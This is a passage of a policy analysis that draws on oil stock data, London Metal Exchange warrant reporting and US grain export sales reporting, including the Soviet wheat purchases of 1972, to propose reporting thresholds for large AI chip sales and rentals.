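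Underground storage is making this problem worse. According to S&P Global, industry sources expected China to add about 271 million barrels of commercial storage in 2026, much of it underground. Kpler acknowledges in *Bucking the trend* that if a company pumps oil from a cavern into a surface tank, satellites may record the gain and miss the loss. China's total stocks would then seem to grow even though no new oil had arrived.

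China's recent stockpiling is a good test of whether rising stocks reveal what their owners expect. EIA's *Expanding strategic oil stocks in China support crude oil prices* (2025) estimates that China added about 900,000 barrels a day to its stocks between January and August 2025. This absorbed oil that would otherwise have pushed prices down. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, soon passed $119 a barrel. China cut its imports to the lowest level in a decade and began drawing on its stocks.

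An observer in autumn 2025 could have seen China's build-up months before the shortage. But analysts quoted in Semafor's *China stockpiled three times as much crude as the US in 2025* (2026) attributed it to cheap oil, growing geopolitical risk and a new Chinese law that required larger reserves. Of these, only geopolitical risk has much to do with foreseeing a crisis. China also didn't start the war, so its stocks could at most have shown that it was worried.

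Ursa Space has suggested using Chinese oil stocks as an early warning of military action, on the theory that China would build them up first. It acknowledges that analysts would have to work out whether a build-up was intentional. The stockpiling of 2025 shows how hard that is, because low prices, a legal duty to stockpile and preparation for war can all cause stocks to rise.

### Visible and hidden metal

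Metal markets have a simpler version of the same problem, because much of the hidden stock is in warehouses that the exchange has approved. The London Metal Exchange (LME) licenses warehouses around the world. When an owner puts metal "on warrant", the warehouse issues a document of title that the owner can use to settle a futures contract. The exchange's daily stock report covers this metal and metal whose owners have cancelled the warrant to remove the metal from the warehouse.

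Off-warrant metal can be in the same building and of the same quality, but it has no such document. Owners often prefer to keep metal off warrant because storage costs less. They can put it on warrant almost instantly with an electronic entry, so a large "delivery" may not move any metal.

The LME's report on aluminium stocks was badly misleading in 2020. Reported stocks fell by 132,500 tonnes over the year, according to the Reuters columnist Andy Home, which on its own would suggest a shortage. But the pandemic had cut demand for metal, so surplus aluminium should have piled up, as it did in the financial crisis of 2009, when LME aluminium stocks almost doubled.

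Most of the aluminium surplus was off warrant. Between February and November, off-warrant stocks grew by 829,000 tonnes, while total stocks in both categories grew by 1.12 million, so visible stocks accounted for only about a quarter of the increase.

Readers could see this only because the exchange had just changed its rules. From February 2020, the LME required warehouses to report off-warrant metal if the owner's contract mentioned LME storage or a right to put the metal on warrant (LME, 2020). Other owners could report voluntarily, but very few did. The figures were monthly and came out a month late, so by the time readers learned of a hidden stock, its owner could already have put it on warrant.

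The exchange later closed much of the gap. Since February 2024, warehouses have had to report all metal of LME-approved brands in their registered buildings, regardless of the contract terms, according to LME. In April 2025, LME began publishing the figures daily, the next day for subscribers and three days later for everyone else. The figures still exclude metal stored elsewhere.

Better data didn't prevent another surprise in January 2026, when owners put 20,760 tonnes of nickel on warrant in one day, the most since 2019. The price fell from $18,800 a tonne, a 19-month high, to $17,895. Home argues in *Nickel gluts to zinc deficits* (2026) that nobody should have been surprised. Visible stocks had been flat since September, but off-warrant nickel had been accumulating in the same places and jumped by 34,000 tonnes in December.

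Some of the traders who sold may have ignored the off-warrant figures. But the transfer also provided new information, because it showed that owners were ready to deliver the metal. A stock figure can show that metal exists without showing when its owner will use it.

Zinc is a more successful example. Off-warrant stocks almost ran out in the first half of 2025, and in October buyers struggled to get metal for immediate delivery. The theory of storage predicts this pattern, and the warning came at least three months ahead.

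Watching only one market can make a metal look scarce when it has just moved elsewhere. In 2025, copper stocks at the London Metal Exchange (LME) fell by a third as traders moved large amounts to the United States, where prices were higher because buyers expected tariffs. Stocks at the American exchange CME rose by 367,000 tonnes, far more than the LME's fell.

### Barrels and accelerators

Like buyers of oil and metals, buyers of AI chips stock up ahead of expected trouble, as when importers in Malaysia hurried to get servers before a new American export rule. A surge in shipments may therefore reflect fear of a restriction rather than a plan to train a larger model, just as China's oil purchases had several possible motives.

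Owners also hold chips that outsiders don't count. Estimates of finished processors leave out a million or more Huawei chip dies, which are much like oil in a cavern. The accelerators that a developer uses to serve customers are more like off-warrant metal. Outsiders may know that these chips exist, but the developer can switch them to training without buying anything, much as the nickel owners changed the status of metal already in the warehouse.

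Chip estimates are revised even more than oil estimates. The gap of 800,000 barrels a day in estimates of American oil demand was about 4%, while the first public estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times the true figure. The EIA can check each weekly estimate against a full survey two months later, but chip analysts must wait for a company to disclose something.

High and low figures mean different things for oil and for chips. Low oil stocks are alarming because users have little to fall back on. The closest equivalent for chips is a low unsold inventory, which could raise purchase and rental prices. That would warn of a shortage, which is more likely to delay a large training run than to produce a sudden gain in capability. A large installed stock is the more worrying sign for capability because chips, unlike oil, can be reused.

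An owner can store oil for a year and then sell it, but an unused hour of computing is lost. The formula linking spot and futures prices therefore doesn't apply to chip rentals. Owners can store the chips themselves, but chips lose value as better ones arrive. Stockpiling them makes sense mainly for buyers who expect to lose access, such as Chinese companies facing export controls.

The most important difference from AI chips is that a barrel of oil or a tonne of metal is the same good from one year to the next. A barrel of crude contains about 5.8 million British thermal units of energy, and a refinery can't triple that by finding a better method. The threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is like a stock of 420 million barrels growing to 1.26 billion in a year without any deliveries.

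## Grain export reporting

Surveys of oil and metal stocks show how much is in storage, but not who has just agreed to buy a large amount. American grain exporters have had to report large sales since 1973. Congress introduced the requirement after the Soviet Union bought the equivalent of more than a quarter of an American wheat harvest before officials understood how much it was buying.

### The purchases of 1972

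In July and August 1972, the Soviet trading agency Exportkhleb contracted to buy 428 million bushels (about 11.7 million tonnes) of American wheat from six companies for about $700 million. GAO's *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia* lists the sellers.

| Seller | Million bushels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Grain | 196.6 | 46% |
| Louis Dreyfus | 82.7 | 19% |
| Cargill | 73.5 | 17% |
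| Cook Industries | 33.1 | 8% |
| Bunge | 22.0 | 5% |
| Garnac | 20.2 | 5% |
| Total | 428.1 | |

Each company knew what it had sold, but only Exportkhleb knew the total. GAO found little evidence that the sellers had profited from inside information. On 4 July, the day before their first sale, the five companies that opened their records had together sold 6.5 million bushels more than they had bought. If they had expected enormous orders, they would probably have bought wheat first. Louis Dreyfus refused to show its records, and GAO had no legal right to see them.

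The price of wheat at American ports rose from $1.68 a bushel on 3 July to $2.12 on 24 August. The government was paying exporters a subsidy to keep the price abroad near $1.63, so the subsidy rose from 5 cents a bushel to 38. The Agriculture Department had budgeted $67 million for the subsidy for the fiscal year and spent about $316 million, roughly half of it on the Soviet sales.

A year later, wheat cost almost three times as much as in August 1972. Luttrell (1973), in *The Russian Wheat Deal*, argues that the sales were only one cause. Harvests failed in other countries, Peru produced much less fish meal for animal feed, and changes in exchange rates made American crops cheaper abroad. Futures traders didn't foresee the rise. In mid-August 1972, wheat for delivery the following May cost $1.85 a bushel, 86 cents less than the actual price that May. Even a complete record of the Soviet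 contracts would therefore not have been enough to predict how far prices would rise.

Some officials had expected the purchases. *Soviet Grain, an Intelligence Failure?* (Marshall, 1973), a set of White House memos, lists what the CIA reported and when. In September 1971 it warned that Soviet reserves of wheat fit for food were near their minimum. In March 1972 it reported that bad weather had killed about a third of the winter grain in Ukraine and Belorussia, and called further imports almost certain. On 19 July it passed on unconfirmed reports that the Soviets had already bought four million tonnes of American wheat, about a third of the eventual total. By 10 August it could tell the Agriculture Secretary that they had bought 21.6 million tonnes of grain and soybeans from three countries.

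Marshall concluded that the main failure was in communication. The CIA's written reports contained the message but didn't express it clearly or forcefully enough. Agriculture officials preferred their own sources and had turned down CIA reports when offered them. After decades of surpluses, they also saw foreign demand as an opportunity.

Large traders filed weekly statements of their grain purchases and sales with the Agriculture Department's futures regulator, but the officials who ran the subsidy didn't get them. An assistant secretary started getting the data only about a year after the sales. GAO thought the data could have alerted officials sooner, although the statements didn't separate exports from domestic trade and a weekly report might have come too late.

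### What exporters must report

GAO later testified that its first recommendation, in July 1973, was for exporters to tell the government about impending large sales to countries such as the Soviet Union. The law Congress passed that August covers sales to every country, but exporters report a sale only after they have agreed to it.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs the system, which covered 39 commodities in 2018, including wheat, corn, soybeans, rice, cotton and beef. Exporters report their sales every week, and USDA publishes totals by commodity and destination the following Thursday. For the week ending Thursday 19 March 2026, exporters had until noon the following Monday to file, according to the *Notice to Members* from NAEGA, the grain exporters' association. A sale is therefore about one to two weeks old when it appears in the weekly total.

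Very large sales appear much sooner. According to a USDA fact sheet, an exporter that sells at least 100,000 tonnes of one commodity to one destination in a day, or 200,000 tonnes within the reporting week, must report by 3 p.m. on the next business day. These thresholds apply to wheat, corn, soybeans and several other crops, while soybean oil has lower ones. USDA's *Export Sales Reporting Program* adds that the department publishes the reports at 9 a.m. on the following business day, so the public learns of a Monday sale on Wednesday.

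The notices give the crop, quantity, destination and marketing year (the crop year in which the grain will ship), but not the exporter or the price. Anyone who knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $25,000, a year in prison or both, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Failure to report* (2012). The fine is small compared with the value of a large cargo, so prison is probably the stronger deterrent.

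Under these rules, officials would have heard about the first Soviet contract of 1972 on 6 July, and the public on 7 July, when the subsidy was still 7 cents a bushel. Even the smallest of the six companies sold over five times the daily threshold in total. But the officials who ignored the CIA might have ignored the reports too, at least until the public notices drew attention to the cost of the subsidy.

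### Whether the reports are news

As with oil stocks, one test of a release is whether prices move when it comes out. *Do Large Export Sales to China Move Commodity Prices?* (McKenzie and Johnson, 2023) studies USDA's daily notices from January 2011 to August 2022. USDA releases the notices during a short break in futures trading, so the paper compares the last price before the break with the price a minute after trading resumed.

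Corn rose by an average of 0.16%, or about 1 cent a bushel, and lost over half of that in the next minute. Soybeans rose by 0.03%, and wheat showed no significant change. Corn rose more after larger sales, by about 0.5% after sales of more than a million tonnes and by 0.6% to 0.75% after sales of more than 1.5 million. USDA sometimes announces sales to other countries in the same release, which makes it harder to attribute the price change to China.

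The evidence for the weekly totals is weaker. McKenzie and Johnson cite one study that linked them to grain and soybean prices in 1975–1980, and another that found that cotton prices reacted to them until 2008 but not afterwards. Patterson and Brorsen (1993), in *USDA Export Sales Report*, found little sign that traders learned anything new from the report, whose contents they had anticipated.

Traders can do this partly because exporters usually hedge by buying futures when they make a sale, which raises the price before anyone files a report. GAO's *Controls Over Export Sales Reporting And Futures Trading Help Ensure Fairness, Integrity* (1985) found that prices moved partly when companies made the sales and partly when USDA published them, so the reports seemed to give traders some new information.

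In *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues* (1978), GAO judged that the export reporting system "was not effective as an early warning system" because the data were often late or inaccurate and did not cover prospective sales. USDA shortened the delay in 1980. In its 1985 audit, when about 14 people were running the system, GAO called it an early warning mechanism for policymakers and thought another surprise like that of 1972 was unlikely.

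### Hidden buyers and missing sales

The Soviet Union surprised American officials again in 1977. The officials had expected a Soviet harvest of 215 million tonnes, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced 194 million. By then the Soviets had secretly contracted to buy 18 to 20 million tonnes of grain from several countries, including the United States, according to Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting*.

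A 1975 agreement required the Soviet Union to tell the US government if it bought more than 8 million tonnes of American grain in a year. Soviet agents avoided this requirement by buying through European companies and the European subsidiaries of American ones. But there were other signs of the purchases. The Soviets had been chartering grain ships since mid-July, which helped push world freight rates up by 15%, and traders in Chicago had heard of big purchases eight weeks before the news broke.

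Export sales reports have a similar weakness, because they can show that demand has risen without identifying the country that is buying. In May 2026, for example, Farm Futures' *USDA Exports* (2026) listed 9.3 million bushels of soybeans and 5.8 million bushels of corn sold to "unknown destinations".

Companies also leave some sales out. USA Rice's *USDA to Step Up Enforcement of Export Sales Reporting* (2018) found that rice exports reported in the system came to only 83% of the customs-based Census figure. The share was 90% for Haiti but 43% for the United Kingdom. Anyone could discover the gap because a second official series covered the same trade. Chip analysts mostly lack a second series to check against.

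### The Agricultural Market Information System

American reports cover only American exports. The G20 group of large economies created the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in 2011 to monitor the world market, after food prices soared in 2007–08 and again in 2010. Panic had made both price rises worse. In 2008, for example, governments banned rice exports and importers rushed to buy, although there was no severe shortage worldwide.

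The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Its members are the G20 countries, Spain and several other large exporters and importers, which together account for roughly 80% to 90% of world production, consumption and trade in these crops. Ten times a year, it publishes estimates of production, use, trade and stocks, along with crop conditions, futures prices, expected price volatility, fertiliser costs and changes in trade policy. It also has a forum where senior officials can confer in a crisis, but it can't force a country to supply data or keep exporting.

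Stock figures are the least reliable. Many governments don't survey the grain on farms and in private warehouses, so analysts estimate it by subtraction, as they do for China's oil. Any error carries over into the next year's opening stocks. In 2018 China revised a decade of maize harvests upwards. USDA then raised its estimate of China's maize stocks for the end of that season from about 60 million tonnes to over 200 million. This nearly doubled the estimated world total, though the actual amount of grain had not changed. China holds around half of the world's wheat stocks and an even larger share of its maize stocks, and exports little of either. Analysts therefore often look at the main exporters' stocks instead, which are a better guide to what importers can buy.

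Those stocks were fairly low when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. An observer could have known that the wheat market was vulnerable, as the theory of storage implies, but not that a war would close Ukraine's ports. Wheat futures reached a record in March, and India banned wheat exports in May. Better information evidently didn't prevent panic or export bans. It may still have limited them, since officials could see how much grain other exporters had, but nobody can know what 2022 would have been like without AMIS. The calmer food markets of early 2020 are also weak evidence for its value, because grain was plentiful then.

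### A version for accelerators

The American system combines prompt reports of large sales with a weekly total, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. Without the weekly total, the Soviet Union could have hidden its wheat purchases by splitting them into about 120 sales just under the daily threshold. Prompt reports alone would also have missed most of the trade in 1977–1982, when sales of 100,000 tonnes or more made up only 22% of the volume of wheat, corn and soybeans that exporters sold. But if there were only a weekly total, a single enormous sale could go unreported for up to two weeks.

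For accelerators, designers could report all their shipments every month, and companies could report any very large sale or rental by the next business day. The grain threshold offers a starting point. Exporters sold 620 million tonnes of the three crops in those five and a half years, so 100,000 tonnes was about 0.09% of a year's sales. Designers sold roughly 20 million H100e in the year to mid-2026, and

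0.0009 × 20,000,000 = 18,000 H100e

The reporting threshold for a single contract could therefore be, for example, 20,000 H100e, or about 7,900 Blackwells. A second threshold of 40,000 H100e for all of one user's contracts in a month would make it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a purchase. At most, about 1,000 new-chip sales a year could exceed the first threshold, few enough for a small office to handle.

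A developer acquiring the roughly 35,000 H100e needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would exceed the threshold. GPT-4's cluster would have fallen below a fixed limit of 20,000 H100e. But the cluster had 25,000 chips, and 0.09% of Nvidia's estimated data-centre shipments in 2022 was about 2,400. A threshold set at that share of shipments would have included the cluster, if the rule had covered cloud capacity reserved for one customer.

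A reporting rule must cover rentals such as Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1, which at about 300,000 H100e was 15 times the illustrative threshold. Each report should name the final user as well as the buyer, or developers could buy through intermediaries, as the Soviets did in 1977. A purely American rule would also miss large deals such as Tencent's rental of 38,000 H100e from a Japanese company.

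Grain exporters report when they sign a contract, not when the ship sails, and the same rule would give more notice of new chips. If a developer signs three months before delivery and needs seven months from delivery to finish a model, officials would learn of the deal ten months before the model is finished. The American rule proposed in 2024 would give similar notice. But some contracts cover capacity that won't exist for years, so reports would need to include planned delivery dates and be updated promptly after any change or cancellation.

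Companies' secrets would be harder to protect than in the grain trade. Any of several exporters could have made a reported sale of 100,000 tonnes of corn to Mexico, but very few companies could rent 300,000 H100e. The public version might give only the number and combined size of the week's large deals, while officials saw the names. Outsiders would then know that someone was expanding quickly, but not whether one developer had signed all the deals.

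A rule about transactions would also work badly for companies that design their own chips. Google and Amazon accounted for over 25% of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The rule would cover Google's purchase of TPUs through Broadcom, but it would miss Google moving them from advertising to DeepMind, because that isn't a sale. The rule could count assigning 20,000 H100e to one team as a transaction. Since a shared fleet can change tasks from hour to hour, the company would have to report something like each team's average use over a month.

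Such a report would not have shown DeepSeek turning V3 into R1, because a developer can train an existing model further without buying chips or renting cloud capacity.
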